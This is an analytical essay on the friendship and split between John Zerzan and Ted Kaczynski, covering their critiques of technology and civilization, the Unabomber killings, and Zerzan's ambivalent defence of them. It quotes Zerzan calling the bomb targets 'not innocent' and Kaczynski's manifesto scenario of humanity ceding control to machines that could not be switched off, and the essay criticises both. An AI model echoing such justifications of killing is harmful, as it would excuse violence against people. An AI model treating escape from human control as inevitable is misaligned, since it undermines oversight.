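# John Zerzan and Ted Kaczynski: their friendship, their split and their dispute over technology

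## What each man held against technology before they met

John Zerzan and Ted Kaczynski, two Americans of the same generation, separately concluded that modern technology had ruined human life and that no reform could fix this. Kaczynski wanted to destroy the industrial system, by which he meant modern technology and the large organizations that run it and depend on it. Zerzan traced the problem much further back, to the beginnings of farming and earlier. He became the best-known advocate of anarcho-primitivism, the view that civilization itself destroyed human freedom and that people should return to a hunter-gatherer way of life. The two became friends by letter after Kaczynski's arrest in April 1996, but later fell out over how much a revolution should try to undo and how well hunter-gatherers had lived.

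Kaczynski (1942–2023) was a Harvard-educated mathematician. In *Letter to a Turkish Anarchist*, he recalled teaching at the University of California for two years to save money, then resigning to look for a place to live in the forest. He settled in a cabin near Lincoln, Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs injured 23 people and killed three: Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, who ran a timber-industry association. The press called the unknown killer the Unabomber. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* jointly published his 35,000-word essay, "Industrial Society and Its Future", usually called the manifesto, which he had signed "FC".

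Prosecutors later described Kaczynski's politics as a cover for hatred, and they had a journal entry from April 1971 in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge". In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Fleming (2024) quotes the rest of the entry, where Kaczynski wishes for revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" and predicts that people will deny he acted out of anger over lost freedom. Fleming concludes that the personal and political motives went together. That seems right, because a private grudge would not explain why he chose scientists and executives as victims.

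Zerzan, born in Salem, Oregon, in 1943, came to his critique of technology through the labour movement. He studied at Stanford, then helped organize a San Francisco social workers' union, becoming its president in 1969. Some radicals already thought him too moderate. A local group influenced by the situationists, a 1960s revolutionary movement, walked out on him during an argument. The Bureau of Public Secrets' *Open Letter to John Zerzan* records their complaint that he consumed revolutionary theory while spending his time on pleas about bureaucratic inefficiency. During the 1970s he wrote about unions and workers' resistance to work. By the early 1980s he was asking whether technology could ever be neutral, and then whether civilization could. His main books before the friendship were *Elements of Refusal* (1988) and *Future Primitive* (1994).

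### The manifesto's argument

Kaczynski's case in *Industrial Society and Its Future* rests mostly on the psychological claim that people need what he calls the power process, which means having a goal, making an effort toward it, and attaining it a reasonable share of the time (paragraphs 33 to 37). He argues that most people also need autonomy, though acting in a small group is enough. Half a dozen people who discuss a goal and reach it together meet this need, unless they work under rigid orders from above (paragraph 42). He considers effort necessary because a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first, then grow bored, and might end up clinically depressed (paragraph 34).

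Getting food and shelter once gave people their goals. In industrial society, Kaczynski says, meeting those needs takes little more than a petty skill, punctuality and obedience (paragraph 40), so people invent other goals to fill the gap. He calls the pursuit of these goals "surrogate activity". A pursuit counts as one if a person who had to spend most of his time and energy on staying alive, in varied and interesting ways, would not feel seriously deprived without reaching its goal (paragraph 39). By this test, marine biology was a surrogate activity for Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who was accomplished at it but would hardly have missed it. Love and sex are not surrogate activities, because most people would miss them. Science, athletics, art and a good deal of political activism are. Kaczynski thinks such pursuits leave most people unsatisfied (paragraph 41), and he blames the disrupted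 power process for many ills, including depression, eating disorders and child abuse (paragraph 44).

Kaczynski accepts that crowding, rapid change and the breakup of communities do harm, but he doubts that they explain enough of modern society's problems. He cites the American frontier of the nineteenth century, where settlers lived through deep and rapid change, often miles from a neighbour, yet the society was confident (paragraphs 53 to 57). He thinks the difference was that they made the change themselves. His main target is industrial society rather than farming, since he counts the settler, a farmer, among people whose power process worked. He allows that most civilized societies have probably interfered with that process somewhat, but he considers the problem acute in industrial society (paragraph 58).

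Kaczynski's psychological argument is weak. He cites bored aristocrats and the optimistic tone of an earlier America, but he doesn't compare rates of depression or anxiety before and after industrialization. His test for surrogate activities depends on people guessing how they would feel in a life they have never led. Someone could agree with many psychologists that effort and autonomy matter a great deal, and still doubt that hunting for dinner satisfies the need for them while proving a theorem does not.

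Kaczynski then uses five "principles of history" to rule out reform (paragraphs 99 to 107). He argues that a small change to a long-term trend soon disappears, while a change big enough to last alters the whole society in ways nobody can predict, so nobody can design a new society on paper or choose its form rationally. Since the Industrial Revolution, he says, technology has tended to strengthen the system and reduce individual freedom and local autonomy. A mild reform would therefore not last, and people would reverse a serious one when they saw the disruption (paragraph 111). He attributes this loss of freedom to large-scale production rather than to wicked rulers. Such production requires huge numbers of people to cooperate and follow rules, and when a decision affects a million of them, each has on average a one-millionth share in it (paragraph 117).

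Kaczynski concedes that his first principle is "almost a tautology" (paragraph 101). This weakens the principle, because if a long-term trend is by definition one that small changes can't shift, the principle doesn't help establish whether the loss of freedom is such a trend.

In paragraphs 121 to 124 of his manifesto, Kaczynski argues that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad. His example is medicine. Medical progress needs chemistry, physics, computer science and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment, so anyone who wants the treatments must take the whole system. He also argues that medical progress would itself do harm. If doctors cure diabetes, natural selection against the genes for it will stop, the genes will spread, and society will turn to eugenics or genetic engineering. He says a code of medical ethics would not help, because whoever wrote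 it would be imposing their values on everyone else's genetic makeup.

Kaczynski is right that advanced medicine needs a broad industrial base, but it doesn't follow that a society must keep every technology it has. By 1995 governments had already agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without giving up refrigeration. Kaczynski could grant this point. Fleming points to paragraph 139, where Kaczynski admits that a rational, comprehensive plan might one day settle environmental problems. He could still object to such a plan because it would be another form of management.

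Kaczynski's positive ideal is therefore wild nature, which he introduces in paragraph 183. The text that The Washington Post (1995) printed defines it as whatever on the planet, including living things, runs "independent of human management" and free of human interference and control. He includes human nature, so far as organized society does not regulate it. In paragraph 184 he argues that nature suits a revolution because it is already popular and nobody has to design a utopia for it. After the collapse people would live as "peasants or herdsmen or fishermen or hunters". He acknowledges in paragraph 167 that many people will die if the breakdown is sudden, because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. His defence, which gives no say to the people who would die, is that a later collapse would kill more, and that freedom and dignity may count for more than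 a long life (paragraphs 167 and 168).

Kaczynski valued wild places for the freedom they allowed, and scenery had little to do with it. In a letter of February 1969 he complained about the scientific management of wilderness, and in a 1979 essay he cited the environmental historian Roderick Nash and defined wildness as whatever organized society does not control. He later wrote that abandoned, logged-over land could be wilder than a national park. Fleming therefore has better evidence than the critics who have taken Kaczynski's talk of nature for decoration. One of them, Alston Chase, who wrote a book about the case, called wild nature an afterthought at best and quoted a journal entry in which Kaczynski disowned "the cult of nature-worshipers" and admitted throwing cans in the woods.

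### Zerzan's case against civilization

Zerzan started with the factory. In an essay on early industry in *Elements of Refusal*, he argued that employers had gathered workers under one roof as much to discipline them as to produce more cheaply. If so, the machinery had a social purpose built into it from the start, and a change of owners would not remove it. He then asked whether the same was true of older and older tools.

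Zerzan's reasoning starts with division of labour, though it did not come first in time. Once some people specialize, others depend on them for things they can no longer do or judge for themselves, and Zerzan regards that dependence as the origin of authority. Domestication, the taming of plants and animals, carries this further. Farming ties people to land and a calendar of work, creates stores to own and defend, and accustoms people to treating living things as material to control. In Zerzan's account, they soon treat one another the same way, and property, the subordination of women, organized war and the state follow. He calls this entire order "civilization", and it began long before the steam engine.

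Zerzan traces the origin of farming to symbolic culture, which he argues had already estranged people from direct experience. He develops this argument in a series of essays from the 1980s on time, language, number, art and agriculture, which make up the core of *Elements of Refusal*. In his account, a word stands in for a thing, a number makes different things interchangeable, and measured time breaks up a continuous present. He thinks that people who had learned to handle the world through such stand-ins were ready to manage it by farming. Lagarde (2022), in a philosophy thesis, discusses this part of Zerzan's thought under the heading "the root of all woes".

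*Future Primitive* presents life before farming as proof that people can live otherwise. Drawing on anthropologists who had revised the old view that primitive life was miserable, Zerzan describes it as one of leisure, equality between the sexes and good health. Some archaeologists think the makers of early stone tools had minds close to our own. If they are right, humans could have developed farming and specialization hundreds of thousands of years before they did, and Zerzan infers that they chose not to because they were content.

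Kaczynski later examined whether the anthropology holds up, but the theory also has a logical gap. Hunter-gatherers show that people can live without states, farms or factories, but not that they can live without symbolic culture, because every such society that anthropologists have visited has language, ritual and ornament. For that part of the theory Zerzan has to rely on remote prehistory, where a lack of surviving art may mean that people were content without it, that they were incapable of making it, or only that they made it from wood and skin, which rotted.

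Zerzan's own allies saw the difficulty early. The primitivist critique of technology took shape largely in *Fifth Estate*, an anarchist paper in Detroit. *Introduction to the Origins of Primitivism Set* (Watson, 2010) collects the exchanges, with contributions by Zerzan from 1981 and 1982. The set also includes a 1983 reply to Zerzan about time, by David Watson under the pen name George Bradford, and one of its sections is titled "Myth of an Original No-time in Primitive Societies". From outside the primitivist camp, the economist Michael Albert objected that language, technology and the division of labour can serve good or bad ends and that Zerzan treats them as bad in themselves. Zerzan would reply that he set out to question the assumption that they are neutral. That reply has some force when applied to factories or missiles, but much less when applied to language.

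### Intelligent machines

Kaczynski discusses artificial intelligence in paragraphs 171 to 178, as part of a survey of what might happen if the industrial system survives. He first supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. The machines would then either make their own decisions or remain under human control.

In the first case, he expects people to let machines make more and more decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones" (paragraph 173). The machines would not seize power, and people would not deliberately hand it over. Eventually, he writes, the decisions that keep society running will be too complex for people to make intelligently, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

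In Kaczynski's second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour (paragraph 174). A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, and a humane one might reduce the birth rate until the masses died out. A soft-hearted one would look after everybody, provide wholesome hobbies, and engineer people biologically or psychologically so that they no longer felt the lack of a purpose. Kaczynski says these people might be happy, but they would have been reduced to "the status of domestic animals". This is close to Zerzan's vocabulary, but Zerzan believes domestication began with the first farmers, while Kaczynski is describing a possible future.

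Kaczynski's argument depends little on whether artificial intelligence succeeds. In paragraph 175 of his manifesto, he predicts that if it fails, machines will still take over the simpler jobs, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers, while the rest will have to be ever better trained and more docile. Anyone would consider extermination an evil, but his objection to the gentler futures, in which people live comfortably under kindly managers, depends on his claim that human beings need the power process. A reader who rejects that claim may find such a future tolerable.

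Zerzan approached the subject differently in *Against Technology* (Zerzan 1997), a talk he gave in April 1997, a year after Kaczynski's arrest. He discussed the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Zerzan noticed that Turing had forecast a change in "the use of words in general educated opinion" rather than in what computers would be able to do. He thought Turing had been right, though not because of progress in artificial intelligence, and acknowledged that Turing had probably meant something else. Zerzan was interested in how a technological society changes the people in it, including what they are willing to call thought.

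### Where Kaczynski's ideas came from

Because the two men had so much in common, Fleming used Kaczynski's papers to test whether one had learned from the other. The papers include years of prison letters and copies of much of what the FBI took from the cabin in 1996, among them journals, notes, drafts and unpublished essays. In "The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism" (2021), Fleming found that Kaczynski had not read Zerzan until after he submitted the manifesto. In the 2024 article, Fleming reports that Kaczynski had not even heard of Zerzan before his arrest.

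Fleming traces much of Kaczynski's critique of technology to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and his concepts of the power process and surrogate activity to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization", Kaczynski's term for people who have absorbed society's rules so deeply that they feel guilty for breaking them even in thought, seems to come from the biologist René Dubos. Fleming considers it the only one of Kaczynski's signature concepts with a rough anarchist equivalent, which is domestication. Kaczynski does not appear to have read the major anarchist writers. He told *The New York Times* in June 1995 that he had called himself an anarchist because he needed a label and no other seemed to fit.

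A dated note on a book, or an early draft that follows its argument, is strong evidence that a man read it. The absence of such papers is weaker evidence that he did not, since people forget books, throw things out and pick up ideas second-hand. For Zerzan, the finding rests on comments that Kaczynski wrote in July 2001, when the two had been in contact for years. Fleming grants that authors may play down or misremember their influences, but trusts Kaczynski's statements about his reading because nothing in the archive contradicts them. That is a reasonable ground for trust, but not proof. Kaczynski could have read about Zerzan before he sent off the manifesto in June 1995. Paragraph 67 quotes a *New York Times* column of 21 April, and on 7 May the same paper ran an article about Zerzan and the bomber.

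The dates are better evidence than the 2001 comments. "Progress Versus Liberty", an essay Kaczynski wrote by 1972, already contains many of the manifesto's core ideas. At that time Zerzan was a former union official taking a degree in history. Even if Kaczynski came across Zerzan's name in the spring of 1995, he had by then held his main views for more than twenty years.

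## Zerzan's defence of the Unabomber and his friendship with Kaczynski

A *New York Times* article of 7 May 1995 made Zerzan the bomber's best-known defender, eleven months before the FBI arrested Kaczynski. In late April the paper had printed parts of a letter in which the bomber offered to give up terrorism if a national publication ran his manifesto. According to *Anarchy in the USA*, Sherman's profile of Zerzan for *The Believer*, the *Times* wanted a fuller account of such ideas and sent a reporter, Kenneth Noble, to Eugene. Noble interviewed Zerzan, who was in his early fifties and babysat for a living. Zerzan told him it was "kind of unfortunate" that these ideas needed "spectacular violence" to get into print. "That's not the best way to do it," he said, but he hoped that the ideas were "about to burst on the scene".

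Zerzan took some risk in speaking up. The FBI had taken an interest in him in 1994 and came to treat him as a central suspect, according to *John Zerzan papers*, the University of Oregon Libraries' guide to the collection he gave them.

### "Whose Unabomber?"

Zerzan (1995) set out his position that autumn in *Whose Unabomber?*, soon after the manifesto was published. He put off discussing the manifesto itself and wrote mostly about how people had reacted to the bomber, opening with an abusive letter he had once sent to the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. He praised the bomber for a critique "in acts as well as words", and he felt "a glint of hope" that someone had at last publicly challenged the foundations of modern society.

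Zerzan had two objections. The first was that getting rid of industry would leave war, the state and the subjugation of women in place, because society had gone wrong earlier, when people took up farming. Kaczynski later wrote an answer to this point. Zerzan also objected to the method. He wrote that mailing bombs was "too random", because children, mail carriers and others could easily die, and that "collateral harm is not justifiable". *Green Anarchist*, a British paper, reprinted the essay in March 1996.

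This narrow objection covers the mail carrier who handles the package but leaves open whether anyone may kill the addressee. Zerzan raises that question with the words "even if one granted" and doesn't say whether he thinks such a killing is permissible. A few paragraphs later he comes close to saying so when he asks when, except in the case of the bomber's targets, "the many little Eichmanns who are preparing the Brave New World" have ever had to answer for what they do. The phrase refers to Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Zerzan then asks whether it is unethical to try to stop such people, and quotes a friend in California: "when justice is against the law, only outlaws can effect justice."

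His example was David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom one of the bombs had injured. Zerzan thought a friendly profile in *The New York Times Magazine* was enough on its own to show that Gelernter was helping to bring in an authoritarian dystopia. The comparison with Eichmann is a bad one. A court heard evidence that Eichmann had knowingly sent people to be murdered before it convicted him, while Zerzan found a man who worked on software guilty on the strength of a magazine article. The argument also doesn't fit the people who died. Zerzan wrote of terrorizing the "indispensable architects" of high technology, but the dead were a shopkeeper, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist.

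By 1997 Kaczynski was in custody and prosecutors were seeking his execution. That year Zerzan told other anarchists in a short polemic, "He Means It. Do You?" (reprinted in Slade 2022, *Does the Unabomber have any relevance to anarchism?*), that it was "time to pick which side you're on". He scorned those who "would prefer to wait for a perfect victim", and he called the bombings "counter-terror", a response to the violence of the existing order. He expressed no reservations and left out his earlier objection about bystanders, perhaps because he thought it did not belong in a call for solidarity.

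### The anarchists who refused

Many anarchists wanted nothing to do with the bomber. Wayne Price, writing in the newspaper *Love and Rage* in the summer of 1995, asked whether the Unabomber was an anarchist and answered "No, and Maybe". Price accepted violence in a revolution or in defence of a popular struggle, and he would generally support isolated revolutionaries after their arrest even when he disagreed with them. He made an exception for the Unabomber, whom he called "a murderer dragging noble ideas through the mud".

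Price's practical objection was that the bomber had mistaken individuals for a system, and the system could train computer scientists faster than he could kill them. His political objection was that most people more or less supported industrial society, so a man who set out to destroy it without persuading them was imposing his will on the majority. Price considered that authoritarian, whatever the man called himself. Price directed his "maybe" at fellow anarchists, many of whom he thought shared the bomber's contempt for organizing and worship of violence.

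Zerzan replied to Price in "Whose Unabomber?". He correctly noted that Price had conceded that most anarchists no longer saw industrial technology as neutral. He complained that Price was denying the bomber support he would give to "authoritarian leftists", and dismissed *Love and Rage* as the work of manipulative politicians who wanted to organize the masses. None of this answers the political argument. Nobody ever asked people to consent to industrial society either, as Zerzan could have pointed out, but that would not give one man the right to decide for everyone else. Other radicals, at the Berkeley paper *Slingshot*, feared that the bombings would bring repression on the whole movement. Zerzan answered them better, arguing that any serious challenge provokes a response and that the surest way to avoid repression is to do nothing.

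Among those who refused to support the Unabomber, David Watson had the closest ties to Zerzan. Zerzan had written for Watson's paper, *Fifth Estate*, until he broke with its editors in the late 1980s, and Watson shared much of his hostility to industrial civilization. Writing under another pen name, T. Fulano (1996), Watson closed *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* with advice from a book on Taoist politics, "not … to destroy what exists but to preserve what is perishing". He wrote that people would have to back carefully out of the labyrinth they had helped to build. He also opposed executing Kaczynski, since he thought a society with its own "faceless machinery of murder" had no standing to punish killing with death.

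Years later Zerzan was still angry with the anti-technology writers who had kept their distance. In *Project Unabom*, a 2022 podcast that Slade quotes, he said that they "just ran for cover" when journalists called, and had wasted "your one chance to say something when people are listening". His criticism may be fair to some of them, but not to Price or Watson, who both wrote about the bomber at length while the case was in the news.

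Price had predicted that people would use the Unabomber as an excuse for denouncing anarchism, and the press soon did something similar. Lane complained in *The Unabomber's Unending 15 Minutes of Fame*, an article for *Fifth Estate*, that Kaczynski had become a convenient media symbol of the movement. *Time* had named him "King of the Anarchists" in October 1999. That December, after the protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, *Newsweek* put him in a collage of "The New Anarchism" alongside Noam Chomsky, Emma Goldman and Zerzan. The attention that Zerzan welcomed had come, but much of it went to Kaczynski as a celebrity.

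### Letters, visits and the court in Sacramento

Federal agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. Zerzan told *Project Unabom* that he wrote to him "almost immediately" afterwards, wanting to know what Kaczynski had been thinking and how to get such ideas into public conversation. Kaczynski wrote back. In Eugene, Zerzan overheard young people he described as "just down with Ted", and he and others planned to send Kaczynski money for books.

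Kaczynski wrote in prison letters, collected in an FBI report and quoted by Slade, that he was looking for people who could form the nucleus of a new movement against technology. He had found perhaps four, and was sure of only two. Zerzan, who had published books and had an audience of young radicals, must have looked like a valuable ally.

Zerzan also visited Kaczynski after April 1996, and at least one visit probably took place while Kaczynski was awaiting trial in California. A reporter who covered the court proceedings for Smithsonian Magazine mentions an Oregon anarchist, almost certainly Zerzan, who visited Kaczynski in jail. A University of Oregon Libraries guide dates the first visit to 1995, but nobody had identified Kaczynski by then. The guide also puts Kaczynski's conviction in 1995, so its dates for the case are unreliable.

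Wikipedia's *John Zerzan* says Zerzan went to Colorado for the trial, but the court sat in Sacramento. Colorado is where Kaczynski later served most of his sentence. Capitol Weekly notes that Sacramento was the home city of two of the three people he killed, Scrutton and Murray. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tracing Kaczynski From Cabin to Court* reported that the trial would open there on 5 January 1998. The charges covered four attacks that killed two men and maimed two others, though the government held him responsible for all sixteen bombings.

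The trial never properly began. Kaczynski's lawyers hoped to save his life by presenting him as mentally ill, which he couldn't bear. He asked to represent himself, the judge refused, and later that month he pleaded guilty. On 4 May he received four life sentences. Zerzan could have attended jury selection and the hearings over who would speak for Kaczynski, but not a full trial, though people sometimes suppose he sat through one.

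Zerzan and Kaczynski were on good terms that spring. Derrick Jensen, an environmental writer who was getting to know both men, thought Zerzan might already have passed on his news when he wrote one of his first letters to Kaczynski. In *Derrick Jensen Letters*, which is credited to Jensen and Kaczynski, Jensen also promises that a forthcoming interview with Zerzan will cover Zerzan's own work and leave Kaczynski out. Interviewers were evidently already using Zerzan as a way to get to the Unabomber.

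Two archives hold the correspondence between Zerzan and Kaczynski. The University of Michigan opened Kaczynski's papers to the public in 2000. The letters are in boxes 14 and 15 of its Labadie Collection, according to Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, which draws on Fleming's footnotes. Zerzan gave his set to the University of Oregon, which kept it sealed for years. Leah Sottile and Georgia Catt, the reporters behind the BBC podcast *Burn Wild* (2022), happened to ask for it in the week the seal expired and believed they were the first outsiders to read it.

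They had about three hours to go through nine boxes. They found many names they knew from the Earth Liberation Front, a network of environmental saboteurs, and signs of regular contact between activists in Eugene and Britain. They also found a letter in which Kaczynski told Zerzan, "you're my most loyal friend". The letter shows how close the two became, but the podcast gives no date for it, so it is unclear how long that closeness lasted.

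### When the friendship ended

An introduction to the Jensen letters describes a pattern in Kaczynski's friendships with radicals. Each correspondence began easily and soured as he decided that the other person was too leftist. With Jensen, the complaints started within five months, at first about the people Jensen had interviewed for a book rather than Jensen himself. The introduction concludes that by the late 1990s and early 2000s Kaczynski had "pretty much entirely split from the anarchist movement".

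That date is too early for Zerzan. Fleming quotes a 2001 letter in which Kaczynski scolded Zerzan over leftist causes, and Zerzan's 2003 defence of his position. They were still arguing with each other then, and Kaczynski didn't regard a quarrel as a reason to stop writing. He had told Jensen in 1998 that he valued "blunt but honest disagreement" and could work with people who disagreed with him.

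Kaczynski's criticism of the movement became public a few years later, when *Anarchy: A Journal of Desire Armed* published his *Letter to a Turkish Anarchist*, a reply to a long list of questions from a primitivist in Turkey. Zerzan had been a contributing editor of the journal until 2002. Slade dates this open break with anarchism to 2006. Kaczynski wrote that nobody could build a revolutionary movement out of "soft-headed dreamers, lazies, and charlatans". His long essay against anarcho-primitivism, "The Truth About Primitive Life", followed in 2008.

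The quarrel began at least seven years before the essay came out. The friendship most likely ended between 2003 and 2006. Those dates are inferred from what each man was writing, because none of the letters that Fleming or the BBC reporters quote announces a break. The boxes in Michigan may well contain a firmer date. The essay probably made a reconciliation harder. When *Vice* interviewed Zerzan in June 2014, he said that the two were no longer on friendly terms, and he criticized the essay.

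Zerzan later traced the split to an earlier disagreement over technology. In August 2021 he told Ishkah, in *A Conversation with John Zerzan on Direct Action, School Shootings, Authenticity, Veganism*, that Kaczynski's insistence on modern technology and nothing else was "almost silly" and led to a "wooden position". He still credited Kaczynski with putting Jacques Ellul's ideas into readable American English, which he called "his great gift". When the *Burn Wild* reporters asked him in 2022 whether they were still friends, he said, "No, sadly enough". He said Kaczynski had insisted that the focus must be only on technology, and so "we parted ways".

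Sottile was struck that the killings had nothing to do with the split. She had just heard a similar account from Paul Rogers, a former editor of *Green Anarchist* who wrote to Kaczynski in prison and fell out with him over leftism and sexual politics. When she pressed Rogers about the deaths, he talked instead about violence by governments.

### What Zerzan has said about the killings

Zerzan has never told anyone to send a bomb, but he has repeatedly declined to call the people who received Kaczynski's bombs innocent. In one of several earlier remarks that Ishkah collected, Zerzan says of the targets, "They ain't innocent", then adds that only part of him is at ease with "blowing them into pieces". In another, he recalls ending a speech by comparing Kaczynski with John Brown, who attacked a federal arsenal in 1859 in the hope of ending slavery. Many people thought Brown was deranged, but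 after his execution abolitionists came to see him as a kind of saint. Zerzan hoped opinion of Kaczynski might improve in the same way.

Ishkah, who is sympathetic to anarchism but not to primitivism, objected that Brown acted six years before a civil war, when many people were already taking sides, whereas Kaczynski's bombs started no wider struggle. (Harpers Ferry was less than two years before the war, which strengthens the objection.) Zerzan answered that he had been "pleasantly surprised" by how much sympathy Americans showed in the 1990s. His evidence was weak, a single secondhand remark by a woman at the local business school who saw footage of Kaczynski in custody and asked why the guards didn't just put a cross on his shoulders.

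In the same conversation, Zerzan made his most troubling statement on the subject, saying that Kaczynski had apologized for an early bomb on an airliner and that the targets became "relatively more appropriate as he went along, as they became more lethal". This extends Zerzan's 1995 objection, because if the bombings were wrong for being random, choosing targets more carefully would improve them. Whatever Kaczynski regretted about the airliner, he did not regret killing Scrutton. Ishkah pointed in a footnote to Kaczynski's journal, where he had greeted the news of Scrutton's death with the word "excellent".

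Zerzan also condemned the randomness of the violence by Individualists Tending to the Wild, a Mexican group that claimed attacks on scientists and later on the public at large. "Murdering random people?" he said to Ishkah. He called it sick and told anarchists to keep away from it. Sherman describes Zerzan as a lifelong pacifist, which is hard to reconcile with these views. Zerzan favours destroying property, which he doesn't consider violence because "you can't violate a building". But by that definition the Unabomber's attacks on people were violence, and a pacifist would reject them whoever the targets were.

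In 2022, Zerzan told *Burn Wild* that he didn't advocate mailing bombs, "but were those people innocent? I don't think so." He admitted that journalists usually found this answer unsatisfying. According to the blurb for his memoir, *The Education of an Anarchist*, he "denounced" the mail bombs, which is stronger than anything he said in those interviews. The bookseller jpc had listed the memoir for September 2024, but it came out only in 2026, from a different publisher and under the title *Often in the Right Place*.

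In Eugene Weekly's *Don't We Live in a Utopia* (2026), Zerzan repeated that he had never advocated mailing bombs and added, "Maybe it's somebody's way to go, but it's certainly not mine." He called it "the sad part" that Kaczynski had got nowhere with his analysis alone and made headway only once he started sending bombs. That is accurate about how the manifesto reached the newspapers, since two of them printed it under threat of further killing. But Zerzan also recalled that when the case first filled the news and other critics of technology were hiding, he had thought, "This is a marvelous opportunity!"

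## Whether a revolution should aim at industry or at all civilization

The dispute over targets began in *Green Anarchist*, which had reprinted "Whose Unabomber?" under the name Anti-Authoritarians Anonymous, a name Zerzan used for some of his writing. "Whose Unabomber?" argued in one passage that getting rid of industry would still leave the domination of nature, the subjugation of women, war, religion, the state and the division of labour, and concluded, "It is civilization itself that must be undone". After his arrest, Kaczynski quoted the passage in *Answer to Some Comments Made in Green Anarchist* and agreed with much of it, but doubted that anyone could undo civilization.

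Kaczynski's reasoning rests on a distinction in the manifesto (paragraphs 208 to 210) between technology that a small community can maintain by itself and technology that depends on large organizations. After the Roman Empire broke up, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair. A modern factory is like the aqueducts because it needs parts, fuel and trained people from many other organizations. If enough of those organizations fail, the machinery stops and the remaining organizations fail too. Kaczynski thought rebuilding would take centuries.

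Farming needs little more than seed, soil and simple tools, and Kaczynski saw no way to stop it. "How does one prevent people from practicing agriculture?" he asked. Nor did he see how to keep people who farm from crowding together and forming hierarchies. He was willing to keep the end of civilization as an eventual goal, but he thought a movement could hope to destroy the industrial system within "the next several decades".

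He also argued that ending industry would achieve much of what Zerzan wanted. Large areas of the Earth are unsuitable for farming, and without modern transport to bring in food, people there would have to herd or hunt. Elsewhere people would have less power over nature, wars would do less damage, states would be weaker and work would be less specialized. These changes cover most of Zerzan's list, but not religion or the subjugation of women. Later in the article, Kaczynski said the movement should leave women's equality alone.

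### One goal and the charge of leftism

Kaczynski insisted that a revolution against technology should not take up race, gender or sexual orientation. He thought equality would help the industrial system, because it would remove conflicts that hinder it and turn excluded people into "obedient cogs". He argued that campaigning for equality would use up a movement's energy and attract leftists, his term for people drawn to the grievances of victims. Enforcing fair treatment everywhere would also require a strong organization with fast transport and communications, which would end up keeping the technology. He compared fighting injustice before the collapse to repairing an old car that one means to junk, and wrote that people could fight it afterward.

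The point about enforcement is serious, at least against anyone who wants both worldwide equality and no large organizations. The car is a poor comparison because people have to ride in it in the meantime, which by Kaczynski's own estimate could last decades.

In a footnote to the article, Kaczynski explained why he thought injustice mattered so little by comparison. He quoted the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who had written in *Scientific American* in 1995 that artificial intelligence stood "on the brink of success". In the manifesto, Kaczynski had feared an elite that no longer needed anyone's labour, and he now added that robot armies and police would give it absolute power. But this prediction is about domination, which was Zerzan's subject, and someone who believed it would have good reason to care how elites get and keep power.

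In his 1998 letters to Jensen, Kaczynski explained what he feared from leftists. They objected to how people use technology, he wrote, but would never give it up, because they needed it to build the collective society they wanted. He thought they would even manage wilderness, and mentioned animal-rights activists who proposed to control deer numbers with contraceptives. As a test, he suggested that Jensen ask his interviewees whether they would eliminate all modern technology even if this released aggression, competitiveness or male dominance. Jensen answered that modern technology was already making male dominance worse. He said that he would go "farther back than clocks" and asked how far back Kaczynski wanted to go. Kaczynski replied that civilization was a curse and that people should eliminate it "if possible".

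By the time of the *Letter to a Turkish Anarchist*, Kaczynski had extended the charge to green anarchism, the wider movement Zerzan belonged to. He argued that its members rebelled for equality and kindness to animals, values that the mass media already taught every day, so their rebellion did the system no harm. "The System's Neatest Trick", an essay in his *The Road to Revolution*, makes the same argument at greater length. In the letter he called the movement possibly "worse than useless", because it attracted young people who might have become real revolutionaries and wasted them. He said there was nothing wrong with gender equality in itself, but he denied that hunter-gatherers had usually practised it, and he told anyone who put the rights of women or homosexuals first to "stick with modern civilization".

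Kaczynski made the same complaint to Zerzan in a 2001 letter, which Fleming quotes. He wrote that Zerzan should leave technology "to the people who are serious about it" if he thought such issues more important than the "technosystem". In his 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski wrote that an anti-technology organization must separate itself "definitively" from radical environmentalism and from anarcho-primitivism.

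The charge is mostly wrong about Zerzan. He did not want to take over the state or keep the factories, so Kaczynski's main fear about leftists did not apply to him. The complaint about distraction remains, but Kaczynski was less strict on this point than he sounded. He advised Jensen to "practice affirmative action but not to preach it", which meant recruiting people of every race and putting them in leading positions. He evidently saw that how a movement treats people affects who joins it.

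### The case for the wider target

Zerzan agreed with Kaczynski about industry. As late as 2008, in *Twilight of the Machines*, he credited Kaczynski with showing why people must overcome industrialism "for health and freedom to exist". But he objected that Kaczynski's revolution, by stopping at industry, would leave industry's causes in place. He told VICE, in *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology*, that tools anyone can make are fine, and that the ones to avoid are those that require "a hierarchy of coordination and specialization". By this standard, the trouble began with farming, which supports the specialists and rulers who want better tools and weapons.

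Kaczynski's own theory supports the argument. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he holds that groups that limit their technology lose out to groups that do not. John Jacobi, in a review based on an incomplete advance copy of the book, quotes a related proposition, that natural selection among competing systems produces "increasingly complex, subtle, and sophisticated means" of survival. Jacobi, a former political associate of Kaczynski's, found this part of the book convincing. But if competition works this way, it would also do so among the farming societies that Kaczynski expected after the collapse. Eventually one of them would gain an advantage from better machines, and its neighbours would have to copy it.

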